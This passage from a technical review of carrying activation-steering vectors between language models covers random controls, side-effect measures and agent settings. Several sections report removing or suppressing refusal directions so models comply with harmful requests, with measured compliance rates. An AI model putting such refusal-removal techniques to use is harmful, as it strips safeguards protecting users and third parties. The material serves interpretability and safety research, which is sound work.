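| Qwen → Ministral | 55 | 30 | 66% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 | 35 | 53% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 | 69 | 25% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The transfer from Qwen to Llama shows why engineers need controls as well as a measure of recovery. The transferred vector removed code from 46 answers, nearly as many as Llama's native vector, but each of the three controls, including a random vector of the same length, removed code from at least 23. Syed concludes that these transferred vectors reduce the misbehaviour by disrupting the model in general, with unpredictable effects on its other abilities.

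This evidence has some weaknesses. Syed reports only whether each control passed, so a "fail" could mean that the control had half of the carried vector's effect or all of it. Gemma's vector in Qwen failed the random control but passed the orthogonal one, although the two controls use nearly the same kind of vector, which suggests that the luck of a single draw decided some of the results. Without steering, the further-trained Llama gave between 72 and 83 answers with code in different runs, so the reduction of 13 with Ministral's vector is barely larger than the variation between runs. Still, all six carried vectors failed the random control, and bad luck is unlikely to explain all six failures.

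### Carried vectors that passed

In their 11-model study, Armstrong and colleagues compared each transferred refusal vector with random, orthogonal and mapped random vectors at the same strength. Each of these controls had almost no effect on refusal. To make the mapped random vector, they took the activations of one class of prompts, added a random source vector to a copy, sent both versions through the map and subtracted one average from the other. This control therefore went through the same map and rescaling as the refusal vector.

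However, they sent these random vectors only through the general map, and their best results came from maps also fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. Refusal may be so prominent in such a map that even a random source vector comes out pointing partly towards it. This is more likely given that they recovered 92% of the native effect with the direction along which 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts varied most in the target, using the prompt categories only to choose its sign. The paper therefore lacks a random control for the better maps. This matters more to someone who wants to know whether the source's vector contributed anything than to someone who only wants the vector to work.

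Bosco and Srinivasan encountered this problem in September 2026. They transferred refusal directions between transformers and state-space models, which pass information along a text through a state that each token updates, instead of through attention. They fitted a ridge map on harmful and harmless prompts, removed the transferred direction from the target model, and measured how often it then complied with requests it would normally refuse. They tested three pairs of models, transferring each way.

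In one of the six transfers, from the state-space model Falcon-Mamba to the transformer Mistral-7B, the effect at first looked non-specific because removing a mapped random direction also changed the behaviour. Across the model pairs, some random source vectors had a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction after mapping. These vectors were poor controls because they had a large component along the direction being tested.

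Bosco and Srinivasan therefore subtracted the overlap. If $u$ is the target's native direction with length 1 and $r$ is the mapped random vector, the corrected control is

$$r_\perp = r - (r \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose $u$ = (1, 0) and the mapped random vector is (3, 5), so their cosine is 0.51. Subtracting the component along $u$ leaves (0, 5), and rescaling to the original length gives (0, 5.83). This control went through the same map and has the same length, but it has no component along the target's refusal direction.

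With the corrected control, the effect on Mistral appeared specific to the transferred direction. Mistral complied with 26.5% of the requests normally, 27.0% with the corrected random direction removed, and 60.0% with the transferred direction removed. The other five transfers showed the same pattern. However, this control requires a native vector for the target model, so an engineer who transferred a vector to avoid building one can't run it.

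The correction also makes the test easier to pass. If a random source vector works because the map turns it towards refusal, the target's behaviour does depend on direction, but the source's refusal vector may have contributed little. Bosco and Srinivasan addressed this by repeating the transfer with a rotation, which preserves angles, so a random vector at right angles to the source's refusal direction stays at right angles to the carried one. In Falcon-Mamba, removing the direction carried over from Llama-3.1-8B by the rotation raised compliance from 10.5% to 44.0%, slightly more than removing the native direction did (41.5%), while the random control left it at 9.0%. The rotation worked only when it was fitted to activations from the same texts. When they fitted it on mismatched pairs, a carried probe that had separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly scored 0.33, below the 0.5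 expected from guessing.

Their results were less clear in RWKV-6, which is neither a transformer nor a state-space model. Removing the carried direction raised compliance from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a corrected random direction raised it to 32.3%. Bosco and Srinivasan count the effect as specific because the confidence intervals do not overlap. It would have failed Syed's rule, because the random direction had 57% of the carried direction's effect. The studies therefore disagree partly because they use different thresholds for specificity, although this can't explain the controls in the 11-model study that had almost no effect.

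### Why the results disagree

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Armstrong and colleagues used the original versions of three of Syed's four models. Vectors transferred into the two smallest, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect. Agarwal reports worse transfer in small models, but this is weak evidence. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* gives average win rates of 71.0% for Agarwal's transferred vectors, 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. These differences are so small that a trend with model size would be hard to detect.

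A bad map is a more likely reason that the carried vectors did no better than random ones, though it doesn't explain why random vectors worked so well. Syed used the same 115 prompts to build the vectors, fit the maps and test them, and fixed the ridge penalty at 1.0 instead of choosing the value that predicted best. The data used to fit the map may also not have covered the vector's direction. The vector is the difference between the activations of a further-trained model and its original on the *same* prompts, so a map fitted on activations from only one of the two versions would have no data along that direction. Syed's description doesn't make clear which activations were used.

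Steering at the last layer may have made random vectors more effective. Syed describes applying the vector at the last token of the prompt, and no later layer processes the result, so the vector can directly change only the first token of the answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector trained at the last layer also acted much like token substitution, with its effect concentrated on the first token. If a misaligned answer usually starts with a code marker, any vector that displaces the marker might prevent the code that follows it. The studies with successful controls mostly steered at earlier layers, so many later layers processed the result.

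Syed's measure also counts some disrupted answers as improvements. It uses text patterns to detect code, so an evasive or irrelevant answer scores as an improvement if it contains no code. Syed checked the patterns against 60 human-labelled answers and found no errors, but this shows only that they detect code, not that the answers without code are any good. Some of the code may have been appropriate, because 15 of the 115 prompts are in the "coding" category. Bosco and Srinivasan had a similar problem with one transfer, which appeared to raise compliance to 92.5%. Only 3.0% of the answers were coherent, so they did not use it as evidence.

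None of this explains why random vectors did so little in Syed's native experiments, which used the same models, prompts, layer and measure. There, random vectors of the native vector's length changed at most 2 of Llama's answers, while random vectors of the length of the vector carried from Qwen changed at least 23. A random vector contains no information about the vector it replaces, so apart from chance, the two sets of controls should differ only in size. The most likely explanation is that the carried vectors, as applied to Llama, were much larger than the native one.

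The pattern of successes and failures fits this explanation. Syed reports an "effect size" for each native vector, which he interprets as the size of the shift caused by the extra training: 614.4 for Gemma, 95.5 for Qwen, 24.0 for Ministral and 18.6 for Llama. All six carried vectors that worked went from a model with a larger effect size to one with a smaller effect size, and all six that failed went the other way. If the six successes had fallen at random among the 12 pairs, the probability of this exact split would be 1 in 924. Syed takes this to mean that some models are good donors of the concept and others are good receivers. The same pattern would also appear if the carried vectors had kept some of the source's scale, making them far too long in some targets and too short to matter in others.

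This explanation is an inference, because Syed says that the controls matched the real vectors in length but does not report the lengths. It also requires that something went wrong in the fitting or rescaling, since a well-fitted map should convert the source's scale into the target's. The fixed penalty may be the cause, because it shrinks vectors from models with small activations far more than vectors from models with large ones.

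Oversized vectors can be a problem even in the model they came from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied native vectors that make a model perform a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When scaled down to the natural size, they had very little effect. The Llama model responded selectively to the task's own vector, but the Qwen model, whose vector was relatively longer, also responded to several other structured vectors of equal length. This comparison is only suggestive because it covers just two models and two different tasks.

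The vector's length probably mattered in Syed's experiment because the goal was to stop a behaviour. In the 11-model study, random vectors failed to make models refuse even when they were longer than the typical activation. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour with a transferred vector should therefore record its length alongside the native vector's, or alongside the typical activation length if there is no native vector.

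Repeating Syed's test with the transferred vectors rescaled to the native length would settle much of the disagreement. If they still removed the code and at least 19 random vectors did not, the original problem was the transferred vectors' length. If they stopped working, the map had not preserved the direction, and the large reductions came from the vectors' length.

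## Measuring what else the vector changes

A transferred vector can outperform every random control and still change behaviour that the engineer wanted to leave alone. Some of these off-target effects come from the concept itself and would also appear with the native vector. The map can add others, because any component of the transferred vector that doesn't lie along the native one also changes the model's activations.

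### Why native vectors have off-target effects

One cause is superposition, in which the directions for different concepts overlap. A model whose activations have 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and it probably represents many more concepts than that. If so, some directions must overlap, and pushing the activations along one also moves them along any that overlap with it.

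*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that superposition may explain the side effects it measured, but this is only a hypothesis because the study did not isolate the overlapping features. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that the vector's direction matters. It found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. If steering had only disturbed the model, it would probably have done similar harm in both directions.

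Another cause is that later layers do not respond in proportion to the push. Suppose a unit in a later layer switches on when its input exceeds 1, and its input is currently 0.4. Adding 0.5 leaves the unit off, but adding 0.7 switches it on. A side effect can therefore be absent at one strength and obvious at a slightly higher one.

The normalisation step before each layer is also non-linear. It rescales the activation to a standard length, so adding a strong steering vector can weaken other concepts even if the vector doesn't overlap with any of them. For example, if the vector is at right angles to the activation and equally long, the sum is √2 times as long as the original activation, and rescaling shrinks the original contents to 71% of their former size. A vector a tenth as long would leave them at 99.5%.

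Adding a large vector also moves activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. *VERS* steered Qwen3 reasoning models to second-guess themselves less often. At strength 1, where the added vector is as long as the activation, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems. At strength 2, the 235B model got stuck in loops and reached the token limit in 39% of attempts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tuned 36 vectors for writing styles in two models to find the strongest style that kept the text coherent. For some styles, the best setting found still gave incoherent text or hardly any of the style.

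### The stray push from an imperfect map

Let $n$ be the native vector and $c$ the carried one, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$ between them. The carried vector splits into a part along the native direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$c = \rho\, n + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

Here $s$ is a direction of length 1 that the native vector doesn't contain. To push as far along $n$ as the native vector does at strength 1, the engineer has to use strength $1/\rho$. The stray push along $s$ then has length

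$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}$$

| Cosine with the native vector | Strength needed | Stray push, relative to the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.18 |

Even when the transferred vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the intended direction, scaling it to match the intended effect also adds an off-target component three quarters as large as the intended one. At a cosine of 0.5, the off-target component is larger than the intended one.

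The calculation assumes that the intended effect is linear in the push and depends only on the push's component along the native vector. Sadeghi and Becker tested this assumption within single models. They built a series of directions between the best probe and the difference of means. They then used each direction's cosine with the difference of means, and the strength that their limit on side effects allowed, to predict how strongly it would steer. Across three models and two concepts, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. For three of the truthfulness directions in Qwen, the predicted effects were 33%, 79% and 111% of the effect of the difference of means, and the measured effects were 25%, 80% and 112%.

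In Gemma, the same method predicted effects of 33%, 53% and 58%, but the measured effects were 64%, 107% and 103%. As with Gemma's sentiment vectors earlier, this is probably because much of the native vector has no influence on the behaviour, so a direction can miss that part without weakening the effect. The table therefore overstates the strength needed for a target like Gemma.

A stray push does harm only if it changes something the model uses. A ridge map fills gaps with whatever occurred alongside the concept in the fitting texts, which is how the sarcasm vector in the earlier example became a negativity vector. The stray push may therefore point toward a related concept that the model uses all the time. If map errors were random, a stray push of moderate size would usually be as harmless as a small random vector. An error can also remove a side effect, for example if the native "I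 don't know" vector overlaps with refusal and the map loses that overlap.

Measured effects give a better estimate of the added disturbance than cosines do. At equal disturbance of unrelated text, the truthfulness vector transferred from Llama to Gemma had 44% of the native vector's effect. If the effect grows in proportion to strength, matching the native vector would take 2.3 times the strength. Disturbance grows roughly with the square of strength, so the disturbance would be about 5.2 times as large. For the sentiment vector transferred from Llama to Qwen, which kept 93% of the effect, the disturbance would rise by only 16%.

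### SteerScope: effect against side effects

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics for steering, and used it to compare 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. The concepts came from a list of 500 features found in Gemma with a sparse autoencoder. For each concept, the team generated 72 pairs of answers to the same instruction, one expressing the concept and one not, and steered at layer 20.

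A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how fluent it was, and how relevant it was to the instruction. Standard test sets covered language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks, needless refusals, social bias and truthfulness. The team ran the resource-intensive tests on only 50 of the concepts. Three more metrics covered how well the effect held up in other languages and how much it depended on the training examples. To measure side effects overall, the team put 11 of the losses on a common scale and averaged them with equal weight.

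In both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on this measure. The prompting baseline simply put a short instruction, written by a language model for each concept, before the user's request. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength token by token, had a larger effect than prompting. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12 on the common scale.

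Side effects generally grew with the intended effect as steering strength increased. Vectors computed directly from activations, such as the difference of means, generally had a worse trade-off between the two than vectors trained by gradient descent. This matters here because most transferred vectors are differences of means.

The researchers built the vectors and chose the steering strength in English, then also steered with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for four methods in the 2B model. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model on the scale from 0 to 2, first for English and then averaged over the other languages. HyperSteer is a trained network that produces a steering vector from a description of the concept.

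| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference of means expressed the concept equally well in the unfamiliar languages, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the unfamiliar languages and 9 lost more fluency. An engineer who retested only the intended effect on new prompts would have missed the added damage.

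The comparison with prompting depends on weighting the 11 losses equally. Some activation methods beat prompting on individual capabilities, so someone who cared about only one capability might choose differently. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks. But a prompt needs no map and no access to activations, so it is worth testing alongside a transferred vector.

### Side effects on safety and capability

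Siu and colleagues looked at safety in more detail, with 18 datasets grouped into nine areas. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured what happened in the other areas. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

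where $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $D$ is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, $E$ is 10 rather than 0.

Social behaviours such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation worsened most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%. Reasoning hardly changed, with $E$ below 2% in every case. A team that tested a steered model only on reasoning questions would have missed nearly all of these changes.

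The side effects also differed between models. Steering to reduce hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across all tests, hallucination steering moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. These were native vectors, so no map was involved. Finding no side effects in the source model is therefore weak evidence that the target will have none. The patterns were more consistent among three sizes of Qwen, so results from the source may be more useful when both models belong to one family.

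A vector's effect on other capabilities also depends on the method used to build it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaging the results over eight target behaviours. Vectors built from the difference of means changed accuracy on four capability tests by at most 1 percentage point. Vectors from principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the examples vary most, lowered accuracy by 20 points on reading comprehension and 14 on general knowledge. Vectors from a linear classifier lowered accuracy on the same two tests by 10 and 5 points.

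FaithSteer-BENCH tests each vector at one fixed strength against three gates. The vector must have a clear and stable effect, lower average capability by no more than 2 points, and keep at least 80% of its performance under the worst of several changes to the prompt. The benchmark tested two refusal vectors, a difference of means and a classifier vector, in four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first gate. In all four models, the difference of means passed the capability gate and the classifier vector failed it. Only the difference of means in Gemma-7B passed the third gate.

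Ding and colleagues suggest that the classifier vector did more damage because it overlaps more with directions that affect capability. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, its cosine with such a direction was 0.086, compared with 0.078 for the difference-of-means vector. Both are about five times the typical value for a random vector, but the gap between them is too small to explain why the classifier vector lowered capability by 11 points while the difference-of-means vector raised it by 1.5. A better explanation may be that the two vectors disturbed the model by different amounts. The researchers chose each method's strength to maximize the intended effect and did not match the amount of disturbance.

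### Vectors that only shift the answer

A vector can raise a test score by making the model give one particular answer more often, whatever the question. Yuan and Vlachos (August 2026) proposed a test for this, called Cross-Rule Transfer, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. It applies the vector to questions that the model already answers well and that have the same possible answers as the original test. A vector that improves reasoning should not change those answers.

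Their main example was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model read a premise and a second statement and had to answer "entailment" if the second followed from the first, or "contradiction" if it could not be true. It labelled none of 4,957 contradictions correctly. It even accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". The researchers built a vector from the difference between successful and failed cases and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to contradictions, accuracy on those cases rose to 100%, and the model's other answers stayed the same because they were not steered.

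They then applied the vector to 500 entailment questions, a type the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the model gave 298 wrong "contradiction" verdicts.

The cause is how the vector was built. The successful cases ended in the word "contradiction" and the failed ones in "entailment", so the difference between their averages mainly captured the difference between the two words. Near the output, steering with such a vector amounts to adding a constant to the score for "contradiction". Adding such a constant without steering gave the same accuracy on three other reasoning tasks. Steering only while the model wrote the final label kept the full effect, while steering only during the preceding reasoning had none.

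The steering strength may account for part of the damage. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength repaired the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but in their own table, accuracy on the original benchmark, which contains both, is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. An engineer should run the test at several strengths before concluding that a vector is useless.

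They also transferred this vector into Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct through a ridge map. Accuracy on the target questions rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, with only 17 side effects. A map fitted on Wikipedia text did almost as well (95.2%), whereas a random matrix in place of the map left accuracy at 6.2%. The transfer succeeded by these measures, but it probably transferred a preference for one word. The test could not determine whether this was so in Qwen, because Qwen answered only 45% of the entailment questions correctly without steering, below the 95% that Cross-Rule Transfer requires.

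Sometimes the vector changes only the format of the answer. A late-layer vector raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek reasoning model to between 94% and 100%. When the researchers read the individual answers, they found that the vector had made the model give its label in the required format rather than reason better.

Relabelling the answer options is a simpler check for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a vector's only effect is to make the model choose "A" 90% of the time instead of 50%. If the wanted answer is always A, the vector appears to raise the rate of the wanted behaviour by 40 percentage points. If the engineer swaps the answers so that the wanted one is always B, the model chooses it only 10% of the time. The average over both versions is 50%, the same as without steering.

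Ding and colleagues replaced the labels A and B with 1 and 2 and kept the vector and strength fixed. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering against hallucination had raised the average probability of the wanted answer from 0.59 to 0.78 with the difference-of-means vector and to 0.83 with the classifier vector. With the new labels, the steered probabilities fell to 0.72 and 0.68. In the other three models, and for refusal in all four, the new labels changed the probabilities by at most 0.05. This suggests that most of the vectors did more than raise the probability of a particular letter.

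A drop of 0.05 can be as large as a vector's whole effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means had raised the probability for refusal from 0.62 to 0.66, and it was 0.61 when the answers were labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B. Relabelling can change the model's answers on its own, so an engineer also needs the unsteered model's probability with the new labels to interpret such a drop. Relabelling also keeps the answers in the same order, so an engineer would have to swap the order to expose a vector that favours whichever option comes first.

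### A budget for side effects

Testing every behaviour that a vector might change is impossible, so researchers often use one general measure of disturbance to set a limit. Sadeghi and Becker ran each model on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without steering and compared the probabilities for the next token:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

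Here $N$ is the set of sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities without and with steering. The engineer fixes a value of $K$ as the budget and compares vectors at the strengths that reach it. As with controls matched by divergence, no vector then gains an advantage from disturbing the model more.

The budgets for truthfulness and sentiment were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. Siu and colleagues used a much looser limit, discarding any combination of layer and strength whose divergence on harmless instructions exceeded 0.1. Even this limit reduced side effects, which often more than doubled without it. But vectors within the limit still changed social behaviours and normative judgments by more than 10% in Llama.

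A low $K$ can hide harm for several reasons:

- **The text is neutral.** A vector may hardly affect sentences from an encyclopaedia and still change the answer to a medical question. Sadeghi and Becker note that equal divergence on neutral text does not imply equal disruption of a task.
- **The measure covers one token.** The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If each token contributed 0.002 nats, an answer of 500 tokens would accumulate a full nat.
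- **It is an average.** If the divergence were 0.4 on one sentence in 200 and zero on the rest, $K$ would also be 0.002.
- **It measures the size of a change, not its meaning.** Replacing "big" with "large" can cost as much as replacing "yes" with "no".

Sadeghi and Becker's results show that steering can harm task performance by different amounts even when the same rule sets each model's budget. When they steered each model towards "I don't know" with its native vector, Llama declined 7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, Qwen 3% and Gemma 1%. A budget is useful for comparing a transferred vector with a native one or for rejecting an excessive strength, but the engineer still has to test the model on the tasks that matter.

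### Accuracy with carried vectors

None of these three benchmarks included a vector transferred from another model. The 11-model refusal study mainly checked its steered answers for broken text. Murphy and Brostow measured how the probabilities of other words shifted. This is more informative, but it does not show whether the model became worse at anything.

*VERS* has the best data on a practical drawback. Vitenko, its author, applied the vector for reducing second-guessing to the source model and the three larger Qwen3 models, and tested them on 400 questions from the MATH dataset and 128 competition problems. Each accuracy figure is the percentage-point change from the same model without steering.

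| Model | Strength | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy | Competition: tokens saved | Competition: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30% | −2.1 | 14% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 32% | −0.1 | 11% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30% | −0.6 | 12% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35% | −0.8 | 23% | −5.6 |

The transferred vector barely affected accuracy on the MATH questions. But the three larger models answered 98–99% of those questions correctly without steering, so many were probably easy enough to answer correctly even with less checking. Accuracy fell much more on the competition problems. Similarly, on a different set of MATH questions, the 1.7B model's accuracy did not change at the easiest level but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. An engineer should therefore include questions in the tests that the model can only just answer.

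The map does not seem to be the main cause of these losses, because the source model, which used no map, lost the most accuracy. Vitenko also built a difference-of-means vector for the same behaviour by comparing activations before the word "Wait" with those before an ordinary step. On the competition problems, the 8B model's native vector saved 8.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while the vector carried from the 1.7B model saved 8.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The two vectors had nearly the same effects in this one case, although 128 problems are too few to rule out a difference of a few points.

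This result covers one behaviour, one family of models and one kind of side effect. *VERS* did not test whether the carried vectors changed refusals, flattery or political answers, the areas where native vectors did the most damage in SteeringSafety. To measure the damage the map adds, an engineer can set the carried and native vectors to strengths that produce the same intended effect and run both through the same off-target tests. Damage that both vectors cause comes from steering that concept in that model, and any extra damage from the carried vector comes from the transfer.

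## Testing other prompts, other uses and later versions of the model

A vector's tests cover one set of prompts, one kind of use and one version of the target model, and any of these can change after deployment. Most of the evidence on the effects of such changes comes from native vectors, but a transferred vector that matches the native one will probably fail in the same ways.

### How an average gain can hide failures

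Suppose an engineer tests a vector on 100 prompts, and the number of answers with the wanted behaviour rises from 50 to 60. The vector may have fixed ten answers and spoiled none, or it may have fixed 30 and spoiled 20. If $n_+$ is the number of answers it fixed and $n_-$ the number it spoiled, the average gain over $n$ prompts is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

which is 10 points in both cases. The two results are not equally certain, because the standard error of the gain is

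$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n_+ + n_-}{n} - \Delta^2\right)}$$

This comes to 3 points in the first case and 7 in the second, so the second gain could easily be due to chance. An engineer who has run the same prompts with and without steering already has both counts and can report them without any further runs.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions to build vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each test question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the score of the wanted answer exceeded that of the unwanted one. The slope of a line through the seven results gives the vector's effect on that question. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions, meaning that the vector pushed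 the model away from the wanted answer on those questions.

A negative slope does not always change the answer. If the wanted answer leads by 6 and steering reduces the lead to 5, the model still gives that answer. But the same steering could change the answer to a question where the wanted answer had a smaller lead.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Some vectors had more effect when the wanted answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", and the letter with the larger effect differed between behaviours. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the examples that produced the vectors, but this did not prevent the problem. An engineer can check for it by calculating the effect separately for each format.

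Tan and colleagues also applied vectors under prompts that differed from those used to produce them, for example by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts were usually easy to steer under the new ones (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), although the average effect was smaller. Vectors also worked somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a limitation because people often use steering to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

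The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models. The correlation between Llama and Qwen was 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the new ones. A vector that is unreliable in the source model is therefore likely to be unreliable in the target too.

### Predicting which behaviours will be unreliable

In a thesis posted online in February 2026, Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out why steering is unreliable for some of them. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Two measurements of the examples used to build each vector helped predict these differences.

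One is directional agreement. A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired examples, and directional agreement is the average cosine between the vector and each of those differences. For example, the differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosines with the average are 0.89 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. The vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it poorly describes the difference within either pair.

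The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two classes of examples. Braun multiplied every activation by the vector to get a score, as with a probe, and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores in each class. Behaviours with higher agreement or a larger $d'$ had larger average effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

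An engineer can use these measurements to spot a behaviour that may be hard to steer, but not to identify the prompts on which the vector will fail. A high score may also reflect the style of the examples. Braun built vectors from seven styles of prompt, some with an explicit instruction or worked examples. Several of these styles produced much higher agreement, but none steered clearly better than the rest. The vectors still steered the model the wrong way on 29–43% of test prompts, depending on the style.

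Vectors from different styles mostly worked on the same behaviours, but often not on the same prompts. For some pairs of styles, the effects on individual prompts were negatively correlated. A transferred vector could also match the native vector's average effect but fail on different prompts than the native vector does, so an engineer replacing one with the other should compare them prompt by prompt.

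In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026), Billa proposed a test that doesn't require building a vector. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer to get a next-token prediction from that layer. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first. Billa also trained a small network to adjust the activation before this step, to test whether the information is present in a less accessible form. The scores with and without this adjustment sort concepts and layers into three groups.

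| Correct answer readable directly | Readable after the trained correction | Prediction for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | A difference of means works |
| Rarely | Often | A difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Rarely | Rarely | No method works at this layer |

Billa tested the direct score on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. A concept's best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama-8B, for example, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 0.77, but typically changed the probability of answers about odd and even numbers by less than 0.01. Scores from Qwen-1.5B also had a correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama-8B, so an engineer could screen concepts in a small model, with less compute, before transferring anything.

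However, a single token can express each of these concepts. The score and the measured effect both depend on the output embeddings, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. When Billa compared concepts that differed in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. The score is also a poor guide to refusal, which engineers often steer at middle layers and which can be worded in many ways. For refusal, Billa relied instead on how well the direction separated the two classes.

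### From chat to agents

Engineers usually tune steering vectors on single chat messages, but many models now work as agents that call tools. Pinto (2026) tested whether vectors tuned in chat have the same effect in agents. *Present but Rescaled* is the July 2026 version of this study, which was later retitled *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*.

Pinto presented the same harmful requests, word for word, in two ways. In one, each request was an ordinary chat message. In the other, it was a task for an agent using ReAct, a format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. The tool always returned the same value, so differences in its output could not affect the comparison. Pinto took a vector for suppressing refusal from chat activations, applied it in both settings and calculated

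$$T = \frac{\text{change in refusal rate in the agent}}{\text{change in refusal rate in chat}}$$

In the main experiment, on 300 requests with Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio $T$ was 1.45. Without steering, the model refused 72% of the requests in chat and 61% as an agent. At that ratio, a vector that lowered refusal in chat by 30 points, to 42%, would lower it in the agent by 43.5 points, to 17.5%.

The table shows the results of a further comparison, with about 200 requests per model.

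| Model | $T$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 | 1.68–2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 | 1.14–1.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.26 | 0.96–1.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 | 0.99–1.55 |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 | 0.92–1.43 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.29–0.60 |

A ratio measured in the source model therefore cannot be relied on in the target model. An engineer who transferred a vector from Gemma-2-9B to Yi-1.5-9B and assumed that Gemma's ratio still applied would predict an effect in the agent almost five times too large.

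The ratio also depends on the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector that induces refusal of harmless requests had at least 3.68 times as much effect in the agent. The ratio for a sycophancy vector was 0.78, with an interval that included 1. Removing the refusal direction instead of adding a vector gave a ratio of 0.93, which is consistent with no change.

Checking the activations would not reveal any of this. Pinto measured the strength of the added direction in late layers of three models and found it 0.83 to 1.16 times as strong in the agent as in chat, even though the models responded to it differently.

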